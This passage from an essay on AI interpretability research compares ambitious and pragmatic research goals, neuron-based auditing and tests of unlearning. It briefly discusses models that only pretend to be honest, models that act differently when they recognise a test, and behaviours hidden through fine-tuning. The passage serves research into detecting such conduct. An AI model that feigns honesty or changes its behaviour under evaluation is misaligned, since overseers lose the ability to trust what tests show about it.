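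All these tests used samples of text, which limits the assurance they can give. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a major reason for studying the insides of models was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description may predict its activations on ten billion tokens of ordinary text but fail on a prompt designed by an attacker. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a small sample could easily miss the tornadoes. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, has raised the possibility that much of what networks contain is "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

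### Full understanding or enough for the task

Whether these results count as success depends on the goal of interpretability. Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two hypotheses about a model, such as that it is honest or that it is only pretending to be, may predict the same behaviour in every test people can run, but someone who knows the mechanism could tell which is true. Gao compares this to switching from printing occasional values to using a debugger, which often exposes false assumptions the programmer had not noticed making. He also expects an understanding of mechanisms to carry over to future models better than tricks that happen to work on current ones.

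Nanda and colleagues had stopped treating that as their main goal by the time they published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), partly because of the disappointing record of sparse autoencoders. They recommend starting from a concrete problem, such as detecting whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and trying the simplest method first. They measure progress on a task that stands in for the real problem and has a checkable result.

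Gao would count it as success to find a small circuit that demonstrably performs a task, and eventually to explain an entire model this way. The sparse models are progress by this standard, even though nobody would use them for anything else. Nanda and colleagues consider a method successful if it does a useful job better than the alternatives, even if most of the model remains unexplained. A bank that wants to know whether its model uses applicants' sex needs only a method that meets Nanda and colleagues' standard, provided the bank knows what question to ask.

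Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, judged neurons by the practical standard, with mixed results. Neurons selected for the purpose detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Intervening on selected neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as established methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that others had hidden in a model through fine-tuning.

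The study also tested "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Models trained this way do worse on questions about the subject, as intended, but when Shone and Dunlap looked inside them, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Showing that knowledge is gone is harder than showing that it remains, because an auditor would have to rule out every way to retrieve it instead of finding one, and a model's facts typically depend on many neurons.
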